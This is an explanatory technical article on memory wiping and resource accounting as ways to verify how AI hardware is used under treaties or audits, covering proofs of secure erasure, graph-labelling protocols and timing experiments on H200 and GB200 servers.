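# Memory wiping and resource accounting as defences against information leakage from audited AI hardware

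## What are memory wiping and resource accounting meant to prevent?

Memory wiping and resource accounting are two proposed ways of stopping information from leaking when outsiders check how an owner uses AI hardware. A memory wipe overwrites everything a machine stores and gives the outsiders evidence that it did so. Resource accounting compares the work the owner reports with the memory, computation, bandwidth and energy the hardware could have supplied, which limits how much work the owner could have left out. Both come from AI verification, a young field that draws on nuclear arms control and cryptography.

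Suppose two rival states agree to stop training AI models for a while, where training means adjusting a model's internal numbers (its weights) to make it more capable. People depend on existing models, so each state may keep its data centres open for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The same chips do both jobs, so a data centre that answers requests all day could train a new model at night. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) uses the term inference-only verification for the machinery that would check such a deal, and warns against relying on it entirely. The alternative, checking that training stays under an agreed limit, is arguably harder but would let some training continue.

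The problem can also arise within one country, without a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports.

### Two parties and two leaks

The prover owns and runs the hardware, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Under a treaty, each state is a prover at home and a verifier abroad. The most detailed design for this setting, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with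 all its domestic companies, the verifier is another such alliance, and each has the best hackers in the world.

A cheating prover runs covert work, meaning computation it does not report. It can keep the results in the machine's memory, for example as a half-trained model that it resumes training later. It can also get the results out of the building by hiding them among ordinary answers on the network, carrying them out on a drive, or using a side channel, an unintended path such as radio emissions or the power line.

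A machine that the verifier relies on has to read the prover's records to check whether they are true. These records may contain model weights, customers' conversations and training data. If the machine keeps a copy, a cheating verifier could use the inspection to steal the prover's secrets.

Far more leakage is tolerable on the prover's servers than on the verifier's equipment. For the servers, Cankaya considers keeping covert channels below kilobits per second far more achievable than eliminating them, and a low enough limit can make covert use of the hardware pointless. For the verifier's equipment, even a few leaked bits may matter, but it may fill only three server racks, so guards can watch it much more closely than a whole data centre.

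### An adversary who must not be caught

The designs assume a covert adversary, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a party that cheats only when it is likely to stay undetected. Such a party holds back when the probability of detection times the harm from exposure is greater than the expected gain. It must avoid detection on every attempt, unlike an openly hostile attacker, who can fail many times and needs only one success. The defender can therefore combine several imperfect checks until the risk of exposure is enough to deter cheating, without needing perfect security everywhere, which would be unachievable against opponents of this kind.

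One complication is that a state can secretly rehearse its attack on a replica of the monitoring system and attempt only what has worked there. Another is that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was fraud or a malfunction, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. A prover that can always blame a malfunction is harder to deter, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants tests beforehand to identify the usual false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating other failed checks.

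Cankaya advises the field to give low priority to developing a chip that both sides trust, though such a chip might avoid all this. Researchers have demonstrated sabotaged chips that differ from genuine ones only in how the manufacturer distributed trace impurities in the silicon, so there is no added circuitry to find. Arms-control engineers spent three decades on electronics that two nuclear powers could both accept and succeeded only with extremely simple devices; one review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities". A party can trust software only if it wrote it at home or can verify it mathematically. Each side therefore trusts only its own processors, and the shared parts are simple optical ones that an inspector can examine under a microscope, such as fused glass fibres that split a light signal.

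The verifier cannot trust a server's report that it has erased its memory, because the prover controls the server's hardware and software. The verifier therefore needs a proof of secure erasure, a protocol in which the server must produce responses to queries that it could produce only if its memory were filled with prescribed data.

### Taps, fingerprints and recomputation

Cankaya's design first has the prover group its AI servers into units that can reach the outside world only over monitored links. A network tap on each link copies the traffic and computes commitments, which are short cryptographic hashes that fix the contents of a stretch of traffic without revealing them. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.

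The verifier can pick some of those hashes at random at any later date. The prover must then feed the matching data into an evaluation environment, a small group of isolated machines inside the prover's facility. Computers from the prover, the verifier and a third party each rerun the declared work there and compare results before anything leaves the room. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails outright. If the recomputation gives a different output, or the computers disagree, an investigation follows. Otherwise the verifier learns little more than that the sample passed.

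Recomputation has to be exact, because otherwise a cheating prover could hide messages in unexplained differences and blame them on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that modern inference software reproduces its results to the last bit, provided the verifier knows the factors that affect the arithmetic. Cankaya lists these as the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and the number of requests in each batch.

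Ordinary physical security protects the electronics. Monitors record who enters and which devices they touch, sensors check for suspicious radio signals or sound, and inspectors take random parts to a laboratory. Cankaya lists memory wiping and resource accounting, along with air gaps and redundant recomputation, as supporting mechanisms against evasion and leakage.

Cryptography may one day replace the evaluation environment. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could show that a given model produced a given answer without revealing anything else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances on one such type of proof. If the method matures, the verifier's equipment would hold no secrets and would not need wiping, but the prover's servers still would.

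### What random checks can find

Let a fraction *p* of the prover's committed records be false. A record that the verifier picks at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *n* records independently, all of them are honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the probability of catching at least one false record is the remainder:

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95.1%. This probability does not depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for a huge fleet as for a small one, which makes sampling practical enough to consider.

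The formula bounds only a share, however, and a small share of a huge fleet's work is still a lot. Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips serves roughly 17 billion requests a day, so one percent is 170 million requests. Lowering the bound to 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. The calculation also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of catching cheating on 1% of records.

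The more serious gap is that sampling covers only records that exist. A training run whose data never crosses a tap leaves no hash, so sampling cannot detect it, however many records are checked.

### Where wiping and accounting fit

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four subgoals, for rules on AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips over several months:

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish |
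|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover really did the declared work, as declared |
| 1.B | The declared work obeys the rules |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no large-scale undeclared work |
| 2.B | No large hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips exist |

Recomputation serves 1.A, and inspection of the recomputed work serves 1.B. Wiping and accounting mainly serve 2.A. They do not help with 2.B, which depends on methods such as chip inspections and national intelligence. A prover who wants to cheat will violate whichever subgoal carries the least risk, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If nothing enforced 2.A, even good recomputation would catch only the provers who filed false reports.

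Network taps help indirectly with 2.A. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which presents such a tap, states that a tap at the data centre's outer boundary stops the results of covert work from getting out but does not directly prevent the work. One objection is that if the verifier can explain every bit that leaves a server, it may not need to care what the server holds.

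The best reason to use memory wiping and resource accounting is that the other defences will have gaps. The prover can hide messages in traffic that the verifier has fully recorded, some side channel will remain that can leak data slowly, and a disk is easy to carry. A state that has secretly trained a model may need to keep it only until the agreement ends and the inspectors leave. Training is vulnerable to wiping because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If the verifier forces a full wipe at unpredictable times, a covert training run loses its progress unless the prover has saved a copy elsewhere.

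Resource accounting aims to prevent the covert work itself. If the declared work, once checked, accounts for nearly all the computation the chips could have done in a given period, they had little capacity left for anything else. Baker and colleagues call their version compute accounting. They prefer to track AI computation rather than electricity or stored data, because electricity has too many other uses and data takes up too little space to find. The method depends on an accurate declaration, though, because a prover who could declare work it never did could use the supposedly occupied capacity for covert work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which analyses power meters as an accounting tool, has to assume that the declared computation ran, and leaves the proof to recomputation and similar methods.

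Wiping can also clear the evaluation environment after an inspection, so that the verifier's machines keep none of the data they read. This use falls outside the four subgoals.

### What there is to wipe

An AI server stores information in many places, and any place that a wipe misses could be used to hide information. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which reports early experiments, defines memory as anything that stores information, from processor registers to disks. The table gives rough figures for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Cankaya collected the access times for main memory, remote memory and the fastest disks.

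| Where the data sits | Rough capacity | Rough time for one access |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and caches on the AI chips | about 0.1 GB per chip | from about a nanosecond to a few hundred |
| HBM, the fast memory on each AI chip | 141 GB per chip, 1.1 TB in all | several hundred nanoseconds |
| DRAM, the server's main memory | 2 TB | 70–200 nanoseconds |
| DRAM of another server, over a fast network | outside the machine | 1–2 microseconds |
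| SSD, permanent storage | about 30 TB | 3–6 microseconds at best, often far more |

HBM moves several terabytes per second, but a single access takes longer than one to DRAM. The disks hold about ten times as much as HBM and DRAM together. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 GB, which fits in the HBM of two chips or in less than 1% of the disk space.

A verifier can use these times as evidence. In a memory challenge, it requests data that should be stored in a particular place and measures the delay. If a server has moved the data to a neighbouring server, it has to fetch the data back, and the extra microsecond or two may reveal the move.

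### How far the field has come

No deployment of either defence was publicly known by early December 2026. On 1 December, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools were not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the centres to be turned back on. According to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

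The effort so far is small but growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May that drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. Laboratory tests of single components have also begun to produce results. Amodo Design has tried wiping H200 machines, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected hidden training from the electric current that a chip draws. As of June, Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. Cankaya's draft has two short paragraphs on resource accounting and a note that others have work forthcoming.

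## How can a machine prove that its memory has been erased?

A machine with a known amount of storage can prove that it has erased its old data by showing that it now holds that much random data. No method can reliably compress random data, so storing it leaves no room for anything else.

Suppose the memory holds *n* bits, and the verifier sends *n* random bits to fill it and then asks for them back. A cheating prover that keeps *y* bits of old data has only *n* − *y* bits left for the fill. Those bits can take 2^(*n*−*y*) different values, but there are 2^*n* possible fills, so the prover can return the whole fill with a probability of at most 2^(−*y*). It succeeds at most once in 256 tries if it keeps one byte, and practically never if it keeps 16 bytes.

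A deletion log does not prove that memory was erased, because the prover's software writes the log and can record a deletion that never happened. Reading the memory remotely does not prove it either if the verifier expects predictable contents. For example, if the verifier asks for a billion zeros, the prover can send them without storing them.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced proofs of secure erasure for wireless sensors that might carry malware. Under earlier schemes, a sensor computed a checksum over its own memory, and the verifier compared the result with the expected value. In 2009, Perito and three other researchers broke several of these schemes. One of their attacks compressed the sensor's legitimate program and hid malicious code in the freed space, while the checksum routine could still recover the original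 program when needed. Perito and Tsudik proposed erasing all of the device's memory and then loading clean software, instead of trying to find out what the memory contained.

Most of the later work also concerns cheap sensors, and its assumptions may not hold for an AI server. The adversary in that work is a virus, which cannot add memory chips. Perito and Tsudik remark that no software check can succeed against someone who modifies the hardware. An AI company or a state could modify the servers it owns, so the verifier needs to physically inspect them to establish how much memory they have before any of these protocols can start.

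Erasure also has a narrower meaning here than in data destruction. The protocols show that prescribed data filled the memory at some moment. They don't rule out that copies exist elsewhere, or that a forensic laboratory could recover traces of the old contents from the physical medium. Neither limitation matters much for malware, but both could matter when the prover owns the disk and the laboratory.

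### Filling the memory from outside

In Perito and Tsudik's basic protocol, the device has two small routines in read-only memory. One receives *n* random bits from the verifier and writes them into the device's *n* bits of writable memory. The other reads them all out and sends them back. Security is unconditional (it holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power) because it rests only on the counting argument above. However, the protocol requires that the hardware is unmodified and that the device gets no help from another machine while the protocol runs.

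Sending the whole fill back doubles the traffic. Returning a short hash of the fill would reduce the traffic but wouldn't prove erasure, because a hash function processes its input piece by piece, and a cheating device could update the hash as the random bits arrive and discard each piece. Perito and Tsudik instead have the device return a message authentication code, a kind of hash that also needs a secret key, and use the last 128 or more bits of the fill as the key. The device cannot start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything that came before. Security now depends on the strength of the authentication code, so it is no longer unconditional.

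They timed the process on a MicaZ sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the fill took about 59 seconds, and computing the authentication code took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm. To save time, the device can process only a random selection of blocks. If malicious code occupies 51 of 5,120 blocks and the verifier selects 512, the formula for random checks gives about a 99.4% chance of selecting at least one malicious block. (The paper prints 99.94%, apparently a slip.) In *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, Karame and Li (2015) later tried to reduce the energy and time such protocols need.

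Sending in the random data to fill the storage is still the slowest step. Amodo Design estimates that a rack of AI servers has about 500 TB of storage, and a 400-gigabit-per-second link would need two to three hours to deliver that much.

### Growing the fill from a short seed

The verifier can instead send a short random seed and let the machine compute the fill. This saves nearly all the traffic, but it breaks the counting argument, because the seed is a compressed copy of the fill. A cheating prover could keep the seed, use the rest of the memory for something else, and recompute any part of the fill when the verifier asks for it. The protocol therefore has to make recomputation impractical.

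The standard technique is graph labelling. The two parties agree on a graph, a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents. Each node *n* gets a label of fixed length according to the rule

L(*n*) = H(*n*, L(*p*₁), …, L(*p*ₖ))

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the parents and H is a hash function that the seed selects. A node without parents gets L(*n*) = H(*n*). Nobody can compute a label without first having the labels of all its parents.

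A graph of five nodes is small enough to label by hand. In this example, a toy rule replaces a real hash function. Each node's label is the last two digits of the sum of the seed, the node's number, twice the first parent's label and three times the second parent's label. The seed is 37.

| Node | Parents | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 37 + 1 = 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 1 | 37 + 2 + 2×38 = 115 | 15 |
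| 3 | 1 and 2 | 37 + 3 + 2×38 + 3×15 = 161 | 61 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 37 + 4 + 2×15 + 3×61 = 254 | 54 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 37 + 5 + 2×61 + 3×54 = 326 | 26 |

Suppose the machine has room for only two labels and must end up with the labels of nodes 4 and 5. It writes label 1 into slot A and label 2 into slot B. It computes label 3 and writes it over label 1, which no later node needs. It then writes label 4 over label 2 and label 5 over label 3. The slots now hold 26 and 54, and the three intermediate labels are gone.

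A graph has an in-place construction if the machine can compute all the labels it must store in hardly more memory than those labels occupy. The formal definition allows only a constant number of extra labels, however large the memory. This matters because the verifier cannot require the machine to fill its working space with stored labels as well. If the calculation needed twice the memory of its result, the labels could fill only half of the machine's memory.

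Because the toy rule is simple arithmetic, a prover could work out a direct formula for label 5 and skip the steps in between. A real hash function should allow no such shortcut, and security proofs usually assume this by using the random oracle model. The model treats the hash function as a table of random values that anyone can look up one entry at a time, where no entry helps to predict another. Real hash functions only approximate such a table.

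### The pebbling game

If there are no shortcuts, working out how much memory the calculation needs becomes a puzzle about the graph, called the pebbling game. Each pebble stands for a label in memory. When all of a node's parents have pebbles, the player may place a new pebble on the node or slide a parent's pebble onto it. The player may remove pebbles at any time. The largest number of pebbles on the graph at any one time is the memory used, and the number of placements, including slides, is the number of hash calculations.

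On the five-node graph, two pebbles are enough to reach node 5 by the moves just described. With one pebble, the player can't get past node 2, because node 3 needs pebbles on nodes 1 and 2 at the same time. A machine with room for one label therefore can't compute label 5, however long it runs.

*One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) uses pebbling to construct what it calls uncomputable hash functions. A machine with storage *s* cannot compute such a function, but one with slightly more can. A correct answer therefore shows that the machine used nearly all its memory, and the verifier needs to send only a short random value. The proof assumes a random oracle and a machine that works alone.

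The computing time required grows with the square of the memory, so a machine with a thousand times the memory needs a million times the work. Karvelas and Kiayias reduced this growth to almost linear in 2014. However, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that the 2014 proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On a 500 TB rack, about 484 TB would have no such guarantee.

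Proofs of secure erasure share their mathematics with several neighbouring fields. *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* describes them as mostly equivalent to memory-hard functions, which take a lot of memory to compute. They are also closely related to proofs of space, in which a server shows that it has set storage aside. A proof of space can tolerate more memory overhead, because a server proving that it stores a terabyte may well have several more available for the calculation. In a proof of erasure, a cheater could hide data in that extra memory.

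### Helpers and distance bounding

All the protocols described so far assume that the machine can communicate only with the verifier. Otherwise, it could keep its old data and forward the verifier's questions to a second machine, which would send back the answers. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the radio so that a sensor could communicate only with the verifier, but jamming is imperfect and may be illegal on some radio bands.

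*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) replaces isolation with distance bounding, which uses response times to limit how far away the responder can be. If the verifier accepts only answers that arrive within a time Δ, and signals travel at speed *c*, the responder is at most *c*Δ/2 away. At the speed of light, this distance is 150 metres for a limit of one microsecond and 150 kilometres for one millisecond. Δ also includes the time the device spends on its answer, so a device that takes longer to answer must be closer.

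The paper proves that, within its model, no protocol works if hostile helpers may come arbitrarily close to the verifier. It also presents a protocol that is secure whenever every helper is at least *c*Δ/2 away. Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, did part of the proof. The model is symbolic, meaning that it treats messages as indivisible tokens. It can therefore show that a protocol has no logical flaw, but it cannot express how many bits a cheater kept or how often the cheater would succeed.

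That omission matters in the concrete version of the protocol, where the memory holds a tree of states and each challenge moves the device from one state to another. Bursuc, Mauw, Trujillo-Rasua and a colleague (2024) observe in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a cheater can discard states that later challenges can no longer reach.

Bursuc and colleagues assume that the cheater has a helper with unlimited memory and computing power. The helper sees every challenge and may rewrite the device's entire memory between challenges, but it is too far away to intervene between a challenge and the deadline for its answer. They prove that rewriting the memory does not help the cheater, because the verifier draws each challenge independently of the earlier ones. For a given fill, a cheater that passes one round with probability ζ passes *r* rounds with probability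 at most ζ^*r*.

They offer three protocols with the same outline. The device fills its memory with data, then the verifier sends a series of timed questions about random locations, each of which the device answers with a simple lookup. In one protocol the verifier sends all the data, as Perito and Tsudik did, and security is again unconditional. In the other two, the data is generated from a seed by graph labelling, and security depends on the random oracle model.

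For AI hardware, the hard assumption to meet is that any helper is far away. In a data centre, the helper may be the next server in the same rack, which can return data from its memory in a microsecond or two. The verifier must either set deadlines too tight for such neighbours to meet or wipe them all at the same time, so that none has spare memory to hold data for another.

### When a missing label takes too long

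Timed questions need a stronger graph property than the pebbling game does. Computing the fill must take a lot of memory, and a cheater that has deleted some labels must also be unable to restore them before the deadline.

The relevant property is depth-robustness. Let the machine store the labels of *μ* chosen nodes. The graph is (*μ*, *γ*)-depth-robust if, after removing any set R of fewer than *μ* nodes, at least *μ* − |R| of the chosen nodes still lie at the end of a path of *γ* or more nodes. R represents the nodes whose labels a cheater has kept. The cheater must recompute the labels along the path one after another, because each calculation needs the previous result, so extra processors don't reduce the number of sequential steps.

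The five-node graph has this property with *μ* = 2 and *γ* = 4. Suppose the cheater uses one of its two slots for old data, leaving room for only one label. If it keeps label 4 and the verifier asks for label 5, it has to compute labels 1, 2, 3 and 5 in turn. If it keeps label 3 instead, it can compute label 4 in three steps (1, 2, 4), but label 5 still takes four (1, 2, 4, 5). Whichever label the cheater keeps, at least one of the verifier's two possible questions requires four hash calculations.

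Let *q* be the number of hash calculations that a cheater can do before the deadline. The security condition is

*q* < *γ*

If the deadline in the example allows three calculations, the cheater fails on at least one of the two questions, so it passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Its chance of passing ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. An honest machine needs no hash calculations at this stage because it only looks up what it has stored.

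In general, if the memory should hold *m* labels but a cheating device has room for only *M*′, it passes *r* rounds with a probability of at most about (*M*′/*m*)^*r*. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 KB of memory and at least 6 KB of malware. The malware leaves at most 94% of the memory for labels, and 0.94^112 is just under 0.001, so 112 rounds are enough to detect the cheating with 99.9% probability.

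They had to design a new family of graphs, because no earlier one was both sufficiently depth-robust and possible to label in place. Each graph consists of two copies of the next smaller one, joined by a dense network of paths. A graph with 2^*n* stored labels guarantees a *γ* of 2^*n*, and labelling it takes on the order of 2^*n* × *n*² hash calculations. Most of these produce intermediate labels that the machine overwrites, like labels 1 to 3 in the example.

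A slow sensor can do only a few hash calculations before a short deadline, so it does not need a *γ* in the thousands or millions. The third protocol therefore divides the memory among many small graphs, each just deep enough that a cheating sensor would miss the deadline. By the paper's formula, this cuts the work by a factor of about 18 for a memory of a million labels. The same method can be used on AI hardware, but fast processors raise *q*, so the graphs must be deeper. Amodo Design used this scheme in its tests on H200 servers.

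### Seven protocols on three small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues made the first side-by-side measurements of erasure protocols. They implemented seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away acting as the verifier over Bluetooth. They tried six hash function implementations, two of which used the chips' built-in cryptographic circuits. The table gives the total time in seconds with the fastest hash function for each case, and the share of memory each protocol is claimed to erase.

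| Protocol | Share of memory | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | all, without a formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | all, without a formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | all | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random fill | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
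| Bursuc and colleagues, large graph | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, small graphs | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

Only the last three protocols still work if the machine has a distant helper. The 90% figure comes from choosing to run 71 rounds, which leaves a cheater less than one chance in a thousand of keeping a tenth of the memory. Covering 99% would take hundreds of rounds.

No protocol was fastest on every chip. Sending the data to fill memory from outside worked well on the two slower chips, which used a simple Bluetooth module. It did badly on the CC2652, where messages had to pass through the many software layers of a newer Bluetooth version, while the faster processor made local hashing fast. The protocol with quadratic running time was among the quickest, because the chips had only a few kilobytes of memory to fill. The trade-off between link speed and hashing speed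 also applies to a server with terabytes of memory, though neither of these findings carries over directly.

The choice of hash function affected speed more than most other design choices did. On the FR5994, the large-graph protocol took 8.6 seconds to fill 2 KB when the hash function used the chip's encryption circuit, and 219 seconds when it was Ascon, an algorithm meant for small devices. However, the faster function has had little security analysis, and Gil-Pons and colleagues included it only to measure the speed-up.

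The experiments timed the protocols but did not attempt a complete wipe. Each program erased a fixed-size array inside the device's memory, because larger arrays risked overwriting data that the program was using. The erasure code also has to stay in memory. On the FR5994, one hash function alone occupied 24 KB, twelve times the size of the area it helped to erase. A data centre server has far more memory to spread this overhead over, but its operating system and drivers are also far larger.

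### A small fraction can be a large amount

Random questions limit the fraction of memory that could have escaped the wipe. If a cheater is missing a fraction *f* of the labels, *n* questions reveal this with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, the same formula as for random checks of records. This probability doesn't depend on memory size, but the same fraction represents more bytes in a larger memory.

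As an illustration, take a rack with 500 TB of storage and a verifier who wants to be 95% sure of catching any cheater that has kept 1 GiB. The fraction is about 2.1 in a million, and the number of questions comes to

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00000215) ≈ 1.4 million

Asking the questions one after another, at a millisecond each, would take about 23 minutes. That is feasible, but a 1 GiB threshold may be stricter than necessary. About 7,500 questions are enough to detect a hidden 200 GB model (100 billion weights) with the same confidence. Three hundred questions only rule out hidden data of about 5 TB or more, which is enough space for 25 such models.

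The calculation assumes a cheater that keeps some labels whole and drops the rest. For the graph protocols, Bursuc and colleagues prove that compressing, cutting up or combining labels in any way gives a cheater essentially no advantage if it never guesses, meaning that it calls the hash function only on valid inputs and never gives a wrong answer. They consider this restriction plausible. Without it, their bound is weaker because the label length *w*, in bits, is reduced to *w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q*.

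On a sensor, the loss is small in absolute terms. But in the 500 TB example, with 32-byte labels and 40,000 hash calculations per deadline, each label's 256 bits shrink to about 197. The theorem then guarantees nothing against a cheater that keeps less than 23% of the memory, or roughly 115 TB. Labels of 512 bytes would reduce the gap to a little over 1%, if a fast enough hash function with outputs that long were available. Bursuc and colleagues present no attack that exploits the gap and leave closing it to future work.

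A recent result suggests that gaps of this kind matter. *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model* (de Rezende, Engström and Reyzin, 2026) constructs proofs of space that look secure when every label counts as an indivisible pebble. A cheater that combines labels using bitwise exclusive-or can do significantly better than the pebbling game allows. A proof about pebbles alone is therefore weak evidence about real machines. The result does not overturn the bound for cheaters that never guess, because that bound already allows them to combine labels in this way.

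These doubts don't apply to the unconditional protocol, but its bound is loose. With 500 TB of memory and 32-byte blocks, it gives a useful guarantee only if the cheater keeps at least about 2 TB. The looseness comes from a generous estimate in the proof and shrinks as the blocks get larger. With 1 MiB blocks, the theorem covers a hidden gibibyte, but the test requires about 1.5 million questions. Each answer then takes about 21 microseconds to cross a 400-gigabit link, which makes a detour of a microsecond or two to a neighbouring server harder to notice.

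## How fast and how complete is a provable wipe on AI hardware?

Wiping the working memory of one recent AI server would take about 43 minutes, and wiping its disks as well could take more than a day. The engineering firm Amodo Design scaled up both estimates from smaller tests. These seem to be the only published wiping experiments on AI hardware, and no follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

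The server is a compute tray of an NVIDIA GB200 system, which has 18 trays per rack. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #B200*, the rack has 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) and 17 TB of main memory, so each tray has two CPUs and about 0.94 TB of DRAM. Each tray's four AI chips (GPUs) add about 0.75 TB of HBM. This brings working memory to about 1.7 TB per tray and 30 TB per rack, excluding disks.

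### A trial on a Raspberry Pi

The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer with 2 GB of memory, and an attached SSD. The hard part was reaching the physical memory, because an operating system gives each program virtual addresses and decides what physical memory, if any, to put behind them. When memory runs short, the system moves some of the contents to disk. A program can therefore write 2 GB of random data without filling the memory chips.

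Linux can expose the physical memory directly, but most versions switch this feature off because malware could abuse it. Even with the feature on, the operating system still paused the wiping program, moved its data to disk or shut it down. The engineers therefore built the program into the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, where it could prevent this. They removed everything else they could, including the display drivers, and had the Pi load the system over the network. Whenever the program overwrote memory that the kernel needed, the machine crashed.

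The first working version erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB and the whole SSD, but it was slow. The engineers then spread the work over several processor cores. They also stored each node's list of parents where its label would go, so the label overwrote the list and the calculation needed no separate workspace.

That left at most about 150 MB unerased. Even this small amount matters, because the verifier has to allow for whatever memory an honest machine cannot erase, and a cheating prover can use the same allowance for something else.

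### From 62 hours to 43 minutes

The next tests used a server with H200 chips, where the wiping program has to generate far more data. The program fills the memory by graph labelling, so its speed depends on the hash function. Amodo Design timed several functions on short inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, because each label is a hash of only a few others. BLAKE3 parallelises well and was the only sensible choice for the GPU, which fills the HBM. The DRAM and disks are filled by the CPU, a 32-core AMD processor. BLAKE3 was comparatively slow on it, so the engineers chose Dual-AES-PRF, which is built on the standard AES cipher.

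Dual-AES-PRF is not a cryptographic hash function. The engineers argue that it need not be, as long as it behaves like a random oracle, but that is a stricter requirement than pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom function is guaranteed to look random only to someone who does not know its key, and here the prover must know everything that goes into the labels. This does not necessarily give a cheating prover a shortcut, but the security proof by Bursuc and colleagues assumes that no shortcut exists.

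The engineers worked through an example with 130 GiB of memory and labels of 32 bytes each:

130 GiB / 32 bytes ≈ 4.4 billion labels

Those are only the labels that stay in memory. The intermediate labels, which the engineers call scaffolding, are far more numerous. In this example the machine must calculate about 2,084 labels for each one it keeps, or 9.1 trillion in all. The CPU managed 40.9 million hashes per second, which gives

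*t* = (9.1 × 10¹²) / (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds

or nearly 62 hours. (The post rounds this down to 61.)

The firm had to correct its description of the scaffolding. Its original post omitted part of the rule that the machine may store only labels that are slow to recompute, and so missed a factor that can greatly increase the wipe time. If the machine could keep every label in the graph in memory, 4.4 billion hashes would be enough, and the same CPU would finish in under two minutes.

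The engineers cut the 62 hours by dividing the memory into chunks, each with its own graph just deep enough for the deadline. They assumed a deadline of one millisecond, which limits a cheater's hashes to

*q* = 40.9 million per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes

Recomputing a missing label must take more steps than that. This construction requires the number of steps, *γ*, to be a power of two, and the next one up is 65,536. Each graph also stores 65,536 labels, which fill 2 MiB, so 130 GiB divides into 66,560 chunks.

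The amount of scaffolding per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so going from 2³² labels to 2¹⁶ cuts it to about a quarter. The example would then take about 15 hours at the measured rate. The rest of the gain comes from working on many chunks at once. If 32 threads each kept up the measured rate, they would finish in about half an hour.

The engineers ran this version on the H200 server with 32 CPU threads and a *γ* of 32,768 for the GPU. Scaling the measured times to the memory of a GB200 tray gave 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes, nearly all of it spent on calculation. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes a newer NVIDIA chip with 288 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 20.5 TB per second. At that bandwidth, the chip could overwrite its whole memory in about 14 milliseconds if the data were already calculated.

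The published figures differ in what they cover and in how much of each is measurement:

| Figure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,900 MB of 2 GB erased | One Raspberry Pi 5 | Measured |
| 40.9 million hashes per second | CPU of the H200 server | Measured |
| About 62 hours | 130 GiB as a single graph | Calculated from the measured hash rate |
| 43 minutes | HBM and DRAM of one GB200 tray | Scaled up from H200 tests |
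| About 1 hour 35 minutes | One 1 TB SSD | Measured |
| More than 24 hours | 15 TB of disk in a GB200 system | Scaled up from the one SSD |
| 2–3 hours | 500 TB, a whole rack, sent over one link | Calculated from the link speed |

### Is one millisecond the right deadline?

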